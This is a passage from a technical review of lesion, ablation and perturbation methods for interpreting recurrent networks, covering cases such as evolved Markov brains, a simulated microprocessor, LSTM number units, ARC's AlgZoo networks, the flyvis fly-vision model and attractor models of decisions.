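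A brain from another run, which scored 74 per cent, used node 9 differently. The node was normally 1, representing an expectation that the next signal would not point right, and changed to 0 only when a signal contradicted this. Lesioning node 9 would probably impair navigation in both brains, so telling the two strategies apart would require examining the gates' rules.

The knockouts showed that one brain used the doorway signal even though it never scored above 60 per cent. No brain could score above 70 per cent without the signal, and most brains that used it did score that high, so anyone going by the intact score alone would have classed this brain with those that did not use it.

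### Knowing every rule without understanding the circuit

Someone can know every gate in a network and still be unable to explain how it works. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, evolved Markov brains to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so one sensor reading was usually not enough to tell the sizes apart. After 200 runs, 18 brains made no mistakes from any of the 80 starting positions.

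For one of these brains, the researchers used knockouts and the wiring to discard nodes that did nothing, then reduced the rest to eight logical rules. At least one of the rules is easy to read:

$$N_6^{next} = \text{NOT } N_4 \;\text{ AND }\; (N_0 \text{ OR } N_6)$$

Node 6 follows the second of the two latch designs described earlier, with sensor 0 as its set line and node 4 as its reset line. But node 4 depends on another sensor and two other nodes, one of which is node 6 itself. The rule for node 10 lists five alternative conditions involving seven nodes. Someone with all eight rules could simulate the brain and predict the result of any lesion exactly, yet still be unable to explain how it recognises a small block.

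Marstaller and colleagues call such designs "epistemically opaque". They also note that finding the smallest set of logic gates with the same behaviour is probably intractable in general, so a simpler description may exist that nobody can find. They instead measured which features of the world each node carried information about, beyond what the sensors showed at that moment. Most features were spread over several nodes, which is one reason lesions of single nodes would not have sorted the brain into a size detector and a direction detector.

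### A processor with its transistors removed

Engineers understand the microprocessor mentioned earlier, in which some lesions stopped only one video game. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated this chip, the MOS 6502 from early home computers and consoles, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They lesioned each of the chip's 3,510 transistors by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the system then failed to draw its first frame.

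| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to one more than the total number of transistors. The 186 transistors in the third row seem specific to a single game. A game is a list of instructions, and different games use different instructions while they start up. If Pitfall is the only one of the three games tested that uses a certain operation before its first frame, the transistors that carry it out will look specific to Pitfall until someone tests a fourth game that also uses it.

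The other rows are no easier to interpret. A transistor that is on throughout start-up would seem unnecessary in this experiment, even if every game needed it on, because the lesion also held it on. Edlund and colleagues' opposite knockouts were designed to detect such cases. The outcome measure was also crude, since a game that drew one frame and then crashed counted as intact. A transistor whose loss stops every game could belong to almost any part of the chip.

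Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own analogy. Brains are analogue, massively parallel and highly redundant, and they adapt after damage, while a small team designed this chip to work with every part in place. Nearly half of its transistors were indispensable for all three games, whereas most gates in Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues' evolved brains could be removed without reducing performance. The "behaviours" were only the start of each game, because the simulation ran too slowly for the games to be played.

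A further objection, which seems more serious for trained networks, is that no transistor could have been specific to Pitfall, because the game's instructions are in its program, not in the processor. In a trained network, the weights hold the program, so units can be specific to one task. The specialised clusters that Battista and colleagues lesioned may be an example.

One could also object that transistors are the wrong scale and that lesioning whole modules would have worked better. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something as large as the graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they don't count knowing where a function sits as understanding it. They also argue that we can't dismiss the methods' failure on the chip just because brains are different, since nobody has shown why the methods should work better on something more complicated.

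"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" correctly argues that a part whose loss stops only one behaviour need not have that behaviour as its function. One clear counterexample is enough to establish this, but a processor is a poor guide to how often the inference fails in trained recurrent networks. The most useful suggestion is to control what the chip is computing. According to the paper, the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step.

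### How a language model remembers singular and plural

An experiment of roughly that kind succeeded in a network with multiplicative gates. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gives each unit a cell that carries a value from one step to the next:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad o_t \tanh(c_t) = h_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the stored value, $g_t$ is a candidate new value and $h_t$ is what the rest of the network receives. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new one enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result leaves the cell. With the input gate shut, the cell keeps 82 per cent of its value over ten steps if the forget gate is 0.98, but only 11 per cent if it is 0.8.

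In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz and colleagues studied a 1,300-unit LSTM trained to predict the next word in English text. They tested whether it gave a higher probability to the correct verb form in sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets", where the incorrect form is "greet". This requires the network to retain the information that "boy" is singular while processing the plural "cars".

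Silencing each of the 1,300 units in turn identified two that were needed for subject-verb agreement under specific conditions. Silencing one sharply lowered accuracy when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, and silencing the other did so when a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb. Accuracy on simpler sentences fell much less, because other units also carried number over short distances.

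But a unit with this profile might store the subject's number, stop the second noun from interfering, or only pass on a number that other units had stored. Lakretz and colleagues therefore recorded the gates. At the subject, the input gate opened and the cell took on a value that depended on the noun's number. After that, the input gate stayed nearly shut and the forget gate stayed close to 1, so the cell kept the value past the second noun until the verb. The units' outgoing weights also favoured verbs of the matching number. Together, these observations are strong evidence that the cells stored number and that the network used the stored value to choose the verb.

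Gate-by-gate analysis also revealed a unit whose activity followed sentence structure, staying high from a subject until its verb. This unit had strong connections to the gates of the number units, which suggests how the network could control when those units hold or release number information.

This case was unusually favourable for several reasons. The researchers knew beforehand that the network had to keep one binary fact, grammatical number, and they could write sentences that differed only in that fact. Only a couple of units turned out to keep it over long distances. If the network had spread it evenly over a hundred units, silencing them one at a time would probably have found nothing. The gates also have a known role in the equations, so a forget gate near 1 has a clear meaning, unlike the activity of an ordinary recurrent unit.

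### A stricter standard for explaining a network

Even a convincing account of two units leaves the other 1,298 unexplained. More recently, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has asked what it would take to explain an entire network. Its AlgZoo collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has studied one set of these the longest, the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

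ARC requires an explanation to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from the network's structure instead of measuring it on examples. It judges such estimates in two ways. The more practical test compares the estimate's error with the error from running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computation. The stricter test, "surprise accounting", counts in bits every coincidence the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the network.

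The smallest example has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. ARC worked out how its output changes in every region of possible inputs. The explanation used 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 bits to check which of two coefficients was larger in each of four regions, and about 22 bits for an almost exact match between coefficients in the other two regions. Training plausibly had to produce that match, so the total of about 40 bits seems acceptable.

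The next network has 32 parameters, and ARC believes it more or less understands how it works. A third, with 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3 per cent of the time, and ARC has not managed to explain it. The researchers identified roughly what five of the units compute, including the largest number so far, leaving out one recent position. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and they could not match these units to any in the handmade network.

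Lesions seem to help little with this network. In a comment on ARC's post, a reader who had tried to interpret the network reported that almost every ablation hurt accuracy dramatically. This evidence is informal, but if it is right, ranking the units by how much accuracy falls without them would mainly show that the network needs nearly all of them. Changing the input was more informative. When the same reader set every number except the largest two to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so the errors must come from interference by the smaller numbers.

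An explanation can be useful without meeting ARC's demanding standard. Lakretz and colleagues' account of the number units would fall far short of it, because we cannot derive the language model's accuracy from that account. Marstaller and colleagues' eight rules would not be enough by themselves either, since running them on all 80 starting positions is just an exhaustive test. The set-reset latch does allow the kind of deduction ARC wants, because its accuracy after any lesion follows from the rule and the mix of inputs.

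The standard also suggests that lesion scores are better used to test predictions. To check that an estimate isn't right by luck, ARC proposes adding enough noise to the network's weights to change its accuracy considerably, then testing whether the same method still predicts the result. The researcher starts with an explanation and has to predict what damage will do. A wrong prediction counts against the explanation, whereas a loss measured without a prediction is compatible with many explanations.

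### Predicting what four units can compute

Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, tested every wiring of a four-unit network on every yes-or-no function of four binary inputs. Four units with no connections to themselves allow 4,096 wirings, and four binary inputs allow 65,536 such functions. Talpir and Schneidman made ten training attempts at each of the roughly 268 million pairs. The input set the units' starting activity, the network ran for three steps, and a readout gave the answer.

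Most wirings could compute only a few functions perfectly, although most came close on the majority of functions. More connections helped, but some sparse networks did better than denser ones. Networks with short cycles, in which two units drive each other or three are connected in a ring, did particularly well. Units that send output only to the readout, and not to other units, made networks worse. According to Talpir and Schneidman, a few such structural measures accurately predict how well a network performs.

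Talpir and Schneidman also looked for minimal solvers, which are wirings that can learn a function but could not if any of their connections were removed. Wirings with short cycles were minimal solvers for many functions. A lesion study cuts a connection in a trained network and tests whether the network, with its existing weights, depends on that connection. Talpir and Schneidman instead trained each sparser wiring from scratch, to test whether they could find weights that made up for the missing connection. A trained network can depend on a connection that it could do without if it were retrained. Their negative results are slightly less certain than their positive ones, because ten failed attempts do not prove that no solution exists.

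In larger networks, which could only be sampled, typical wirings failed even to approximate a randomly chosen function. Adding short cycles again helped, and it helped more than adding connections that gave units the same reach without such cycles. The benefit therefore seems to come from the feedback itself, not just from more units being able to influence one another.

These predictions cover how much a network can do, but not what any unit in it does. Two networks with the same wiring can compute different functions once training has set their weights, and the same unit might store a bit in one and compare two inputs in the other. Talpir and Schneidman's catalogue could still be very useful for studying what units do, because four-unit networks are small enough to lesion every unit and connection in every successful solution and check how often the losses match what the parts compute.

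## How far do the kind of lesion, the network's dynamics and relearning change the result?

Even the results of a complete catalogue of lesions would depend on how the experimenter makes them. In the latch, for example, fixing the inverter's output at 1 instead of 0 tripled the loss. Signals in a trained network take a range of values, so the experimenter has many more replacements to choose from.

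### What takes the signal's place

Zero replacement removes everything that a unit or connection sends, including any steady background level that the rest of the network depends on. Mean replacement keeps the background and removes only the variation around it. Counterfactual replacement substitutes the signal from a different input, such as the signal for leftward motion when the input is rightward motion. This tests whether the signal helps the network distinguish those two inputs.

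If the replacement disturbs the network only slightly, the loss is approximately

$$\text{loss} \approx g\,(s - r)$$

where $s$ is the original signal, $r$ is the replacement, and $g$ is how strongly performance depends on a small change in the signal. Take two connections with the same $g$. One always carries 10, and the other carries +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion. When the network receives rightward motion, the sizes of $s - r$ are:

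| Replacement | Steady connection | Informative connection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 2 |

Zero replacement makes the steady connection look ten times as important as the informative one, although the steady connection carries no information about direction. The other replacements give it no importance, which is also misleading if the network needs its steady input to work.

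Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much the choice matters in flyvis, a recurrent model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its designers took the wiring of 64 cell types from a connectome, a map of a real nervous system's connections, and trained the remaining 734 parameters to estimate how an image moves. All connections from one cell type to another share a single adjustable strength, so the model's roughly 1.5 million connections fall into 604 classes. In each of ten trained copies, Dhawan disabled each class in turn and measured two behaviours: signalling the direction of a moving striped pattern, and a reversed response to a pattern whose stripes swapped light and dark as they moved.

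On average, 6.6 of the 20 most important classes for the first behaviour, and 5.3 for the second, stayed in the top 20 under all three replacements. Three random lists of 20 would share 0.02 classes on average, so the overlap is more than chance, but about two thirds of any one list drops out under at least one other replacement. Noise can't explain these dropouts, because the top 20 stayed the same whenever Dhawan repeated a measurement.

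Dhawan also tested edge attribution patching, which estimates each loss from the formula above instead of making the lesion. With $r$ set to zero, the estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.13 with the losses measured under mean replacement. Using the actual replacement signal for $r$ raised the correlation to 0.87. The estimates with $r$ set to zero still tended to be high for the most important classes, so they were adequate for finding candidates but nearly useless for comparing effect sizes.

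Mean replacement can also mislead, because a connection's average signal over the test film can carry information about that film. Dhawan demonstrated this by keeping a few classes intact and replacing all the others with such averages. In 16 of 20 searches, a small set of classes, typically four or five, reproduced the intact model's output on at least six of eight films. Only three of those sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. In the other 13, the information about the film must have come from the replacement signals. Dhawan therefore used averages from films with motion in other directions for the main results.

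With zero replacement, no search found a working set of 60 or fewer classes. Circuits built from the classes with the largest single-lesion losses needed a median of 320 of the 604 classes to reach the same standard. Ranking classes by single-lesion loss was evidently a poor way to build a working circuit, even though Dhawan had measured every loss directly.

### Removing a unit or silencing its output

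A unit in a recurrent network can usually affect the answer both directly, through the readout, and indirectly, by sending signals back into the network that shape later activity. Dhawan silenced T4 and T5, the cells that detect motion in the fly, and this severely impaired most copies of the model. But T4 and T5 make up eight of the 34 cell types that feed the output stage, so the impairment doesn't show whether the recurrent circuit depended on them or the output stage lost their input.

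In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) trained 50 agents with a 128-unit LSTM on each of two tasks. In one, the agents judged which of two stimuli had lasted longer. In the other, they had to remember a stimulus across a delay of 40 time steps and then choose the alternative.

They damaged the trained agents in two ways. In the "lesion" experiments, they set a unit's activity and its stored value to zero in the running network. In the "silencing" experiments, they let the LSTM run normally, copied its activity at each step, set the chosen units to zero in the copy, and passed only the copy to the output layers. Leaving out the LSTM's details, the two procedures are

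$$\text{Removal:}\quad h_{t+1} = F(m \odot h_t,\, x_t), \qquad z_t = W_{out}(m \odot h_t)$$

$$\text{Output silencing:}\quad h_{t+1} = F(h_t,\, x_t), \qquad z_t = W_{out}(m \odot h_t)$$

where $F$ is the update rule, and $m$ contains a 0 for each damaged unit and a 1 for every other. The symbol ⊙ means that each unit's activity is multiplied by its own entry in $m$. The readout is damaged in the same way in both cases, but only removal changes the activity from which the next state is computed. In a layer whose units do not feed back into one another, the two procedures would be identical.

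Lin and colleagues had to silence many more units than they had to remove to cause the same drop in performance. The uniform network from earlier, in which all units excite one another equally, may help explain why. When each unit's incoming weights add up to 1.5, the network stores a 1 as an activity of 0.86. Suppose the readout averages over all the units, including the damaged ones, and counts anything above 0.3 as a 1. Silencing outputs lowers the average but leaves the feedback that sustains the memory intact, so the readout fails when about 65 per cent of units are silenced. Removing units also weakens that feedback, so the readout fails when about 29 per cent are removed.

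A control task supports this explanation. Removing units did much less harm when the correct choice after the delay was always "left", so the agent had nothing to remember. The loss in the memory task therefore seems to come largely from disrupting the activity that carries information across the delay.

Lin and colleagues also compared the effects of removing different types of unit. "Time cells" are most active at particular moments, while "ramping cells" grow steadily more or less active. Neuroscientists have found both in animals and suspect they help keep track of time. Removing either type caused about the same loss as removing random units, even in the task that required judging durations. This counts against a special role for them, but less strongly than it seems, because a random selection must have included plenty of both types. They were far more common in the agents than in brains,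 and many units belonged to both.

A third lesion that cuts only a unit's feedback, like the one Aharonov-Barki and colleagues used on output units, would complete the comparison.

### The phase plane of a decision

How much the feedback matters depends on the network's dynamics. These are easiest to picture in a network that makes a choice. *Streaming Variational Monte Carlo* describes a standard example with two groups of excitatory neurons, each favouring one answer. Neurons within a group excite one another, and the groups compete through shared inhibition. Plotting one group's activity against the other's gives the phase plane, where each point is a state of the network and an arrow shows where the activity will move next. The plane has two attractors, one for each choice, and a boundary between the states that lead to each.

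Much of this picture fits into a single equation for $x$, the difference between the activities of the two groups:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x - x^3 + s$$

Here $s$ is the evidence, positive if it favours the first group, and $a$ is the net strength of the feedback. When $s = 0$ and $a > 0$, the attractors are at $x = \pm\sqrt a$ and the boundary is at $x = 0$. If $a$ falls to zero or below, the attractors merge into one at $x = 0$, and the network can no longer hold either choice.

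Damage that weakens both groups lowers $a$, which has little effect on the choices until the attractors merge. Damaging one group more than the other acts like adding a constant $b$ to the evidence. The network then makes the wrong choice only when the evidence opposes $b$ and is weaker than it, so a test with only easy decisions may show no loss.

*Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* studies recurrent networks trained to make perceptual decisions. The researchers disabled part of each network and found that the change in its phase plane predicted how much its behaviour would be disrupted. They also developed a "Functional Integrity Index", which measures how far a perturbation alters the network's computation and predicts this disruption. Inactivation had weaker effects in more distributed networks, where pathways outside the inactivated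 part could compensate.

The same study found that graded measures such as reaction time revealed the damage more readily than choices did. In the equation above, as long as $x$ is small enough to ignore the cubic term, the time taken to reach a decision threshold $\theta$ is

$$T = \frac{1}{a}\ln\left(1 + \frac{a\,\theta}{s}\right)$$

With $a = 5$ per second, $\theta = 0.5$ and $s = 0.25$ per second, a decision takes 0.48 seconds. If a lesion halves the evidence that reaches the network, the decision takes 0.61 seconds, but $x$ still moves in the right direction and the choice is correct. Severity measured by accuracy would be 0, even though the reaction time would be more than a quarter longer. With noise, the loss of evidence would also cause some errors, mostly on hard decisions.

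According to the study's preprint abstract, the effects also varied considerably between tasks performed by the same circuit. This is unsurprising given the phase plane, because each task's inputs can move the units to steeper or flatter parts of their response curves, which changes the effective feedback. Suppose $a$ is 0.6 during one task and 0.2 during another, and a lesion lowers both by 0.3. The attractors move from ±0.77 to ±0.55 in the first task, where the network can still hold a choice, but disappear in the second.

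Piet, Erlich and colleagues (2017), in *Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making Are Explained by Bistable Attractor Dynamics*, took a similar approach to a real brain. They used two-node attractor networks to explain the effects of inactivating the frontal orienting fields, a region of the rat's frontal cortex, during decisions. The experiments had already been done, and explaining known results is easier than predicting new ones.

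### What two dimensions can miss

A two-dimensional phase plane can approximate a trained network with hundreds of units if the activity that matters stays close to a plane. Even then, the plane may not contain two fixed points, since networks trained on the same task can use limit cycles instead. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) studied a case in which most of the activity lay close to a plane, but important parts of the computation did not.

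Hawes and Nolan's agents had to stop in a reward zone on a track. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so an agent had to work out its position by adding up its speed over time. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the patterns of activity across the network that accounted for most of its variation. The first two components formed a loop that mapped onto positions along the track.

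They then held selected components at fixed values while the rest of the network kept running. For the first two components, the type of failure depended on the values chosen. With values for a position far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. With values for a position in or just before the zone, it stopped all along the track.

The sixth component accounted for only 4.1 per cent of the variance, but holding it fixed reduced performance without cues by 93 per cent. This intervention hardly affected how well Hawes and Nolan could decode the agent's position from the network's activity. The activity also stayed within its normal range, so the loss was not just due to forcing the network into an abnormal state. By contrast, making all the recurrent weights 10 per cent stronger drove the activity far outside that range, and the agent earned only 12.8 per cent of the rewards.

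A neuron's weight in the main components did not reliably show whether it influenced behaviour. When Hawes and Nolan selected neurons by their measured effect on behaviour, perturbing fewer than 2 per cent of the network's neurons predictably shifted where the agent stopped. They had to perturb larger groups when they selected neurons by component weights alone.

The connections explained part of this. Hawes and Nolan split the recurrent weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. The two strongest modes closely matched the first two components of activity and tracked position. A network rebuilt from only the five strongest modes still earned over 75 per cent of the rewards at the speeds used in training. But earning more than 99 per cent took at least 224 modes, and at one range of speeds outside training, even a network with 128 modes earned no rewards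 without cues.

The weak modes corrected errors. After a sudden change of speed, even the intact network's position estimate was briefly wrong, but it recovered on the next time step. It did not recover when only the two strongest modes were left. Removing the weak modes' influence on either of the two strong ones quickly reduced uncued rewards to zero. An experimenter looking only at the plane of the first two components would see where the estimate went wrong, but would miss the many small signals that normally correct it.

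### Can a fitted network predict a targeted perturbation?

All of these predictions came from networks whose weights the researchers knew. In a brain, they would first have to fit a model to recordings or wiring, and a model that fits well may still respond to damage or stimulation differently from the brain. For example, if neuron B's activity always follows neuron A's, a model in which A drives B may fit the recordings as well as a model in which a third neuron drives both. The two models make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter silences A.

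As Dhawan notes, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showed in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025) that a network's connections alone often don't determine its dynamics. Recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can resolve the uncertainty. However, predicting the activity of unrecorded neurons is different from predicting how an altered circuit will behave.

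The 50 released flyvis models have the same wiring and training task, but the same lesion affected them very differently. After Dhawan silenced the outputs of T4 and T5, 18 models no longer reproduced their intact output on any of the eight films, while two still did so on six. Whether the lesion severely impaired a model had no detectable relation to its rank by task error or its accuracy on simple moving patterns. A single model is therefore a poor basis for predicting what silencing these cells would do in a fly, but measuring the effect in a fly would help identify which models to discard.

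A study of neurons grown on electrode arrays had more success predicting the effects of targeted stimulation. The researchers stimulated one site at a time and recorded the response across the whole culture. They could predict the spatial pattern of the responses from short recordings made without stimulation, using a simple statistical measure of how activity at one site relates to activity at another. They did not fit a network model. Spontaneous activity therefore predicted where a disturbance would spread, but the study could not test whether it also predicts which ability would be impaired, because the cultures had no task to perform.

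### Compensation without learning

Feedback made damage worse in Lin and colleagues' memory task, but it can offset damage in other networks. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, proposed that networks with a tight balance of excitation and inhibition compensate for lost neurons instantly, without changing any connections.

A simplified version needs only $N$ identical neurons that together represent a signal $x$. Feedback inhibition subtracts their current estimate, $\hat x$, from the input, so each neuron fires at a rate $r = g(x - \hat x)$, where $g$ is its sensitivity. If the estimate is the sum of all the rates, then

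$$\hat x = \frac{N g}{1 + N g}\,x$$

With $g = 1$ and 100 neurons, the estimate is 99.0 per cent of the signal. Removing half of the neurons lowers it only to 98.0 per cent, because the remaining neurons receive less inhibition and fire almost twice as fast. Silencing the same 50 neurons' outputs to the readout while leaving their feedback intact would lower the estimate to 49.5 per cent, because inhibition of the other neurons would not change and they would not fire faster.

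This is the opposite of the result in the LSTM agents, where removing units did more harm than silencing their outputs, so neither kind of lesion is always more severe. Removal tends to be worse when feedback sustains a memory, but it can be nearly harmless when feedback corrects an error.

*Learning to represent signals spike by spike* describes a similar effect in a simulated network that lost a group of neurons with similar preferences. The remaining neurons changed their preferences and responded more strongly, partly compensating for the loss before any learning could occur. An experimenter who recorded only the damaged network might conclude that these neurons had always responded this way. Barrett and colleagues place the limit of compensation, the "recovery boundary", at the point where excitation and inhibition no longer balance.

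### Recovery through relearning

Learning can also hide damage, but it takes longer. In *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning*, networks that could keep learning during the inactivation recovered quickly, often in much less time than their original training took.

A damaged network usually has a head start in relearning because its remaining weights still hold much of the solution. In the uniform network, removing 40 per cent of the units reduces the sum of the weights coming into each survivor to 0.9, too little to store a 1. Strengthening the surviving connections by a third brings the sum to 1.2 and restores a stored activity of 0.66. Even if the readout still averages over the dead units, its output is 0.40, above the threshold of 0.3. Training has to make only one adjustment in this example, whereas a network with random weights would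 first have to develop the right pattern of connections.

Relearning can shrink the measured loss during testing. Suppose a lesion initially lowers accuracy by 40 points, and feedback on each trial lets the network halve the deficit every ten trials. Averaged over 100 trials, the loss is only about 6 points. Lashley's maze scores had this problem because he counted the errors rats made while relearning. A rat could score badly because it had forgotten the maze or because it had become slower to learn.

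When Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced an area of monkeys' parietal cortex that is thought to play a role in perceptual decisions, the monkeys' choices became biased. The bias disappeared over about 30 minutes even though the area remained silenced, and it was smaller in later sessions. Instant rebalancing would have removed the bias much sooner, and the smaller bias in later sessions suggests some form of learning. Jeurissen and colleagues propose that compensation by unaffected circuits may explain why other inactivation experiments found weak effects or none.

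In an artificial network, the experimenter can freeze the weights after a lesion, measure the immediate performance loss, then retrain the network and measure the loss that remains. If the immediate loss is large and the remaining loss is small, the intact network relied on the lesioned part, but the rest could learn to compensate. The remaining loss alone would not distinguish this case from one in which the part had never mattered. A large remaining loss is stronger evidence that the task needs the part, although the training may have failed to find a solution that exists.

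A small lasting deficit also doesn't mean that the network could have learned the task without the lesioned part. Keskin's fast units were mostly dispensable after training but seemed to help networks learn. To separate a part's role in learning the task from its role in performing it, an experimenter would need to compare relearning after the lesion with training from scratch without the part, and give the intact network the same amount of extra training as a control.

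A recovered score also doesn't mean that the network works as it did before. Hawes and Nolan's agents could lose most of their connection modes and still do fairly well at familiar speeds, so tests of a recovered network should also include unfamiliar conditions and measure its reaction times. Repeating the original single lesions after recovery would be even more informative. If silencing a group of units lowered the score by 2 points before the damage and lowers it by 30 after recovery, the network has come to depend much more on that group.
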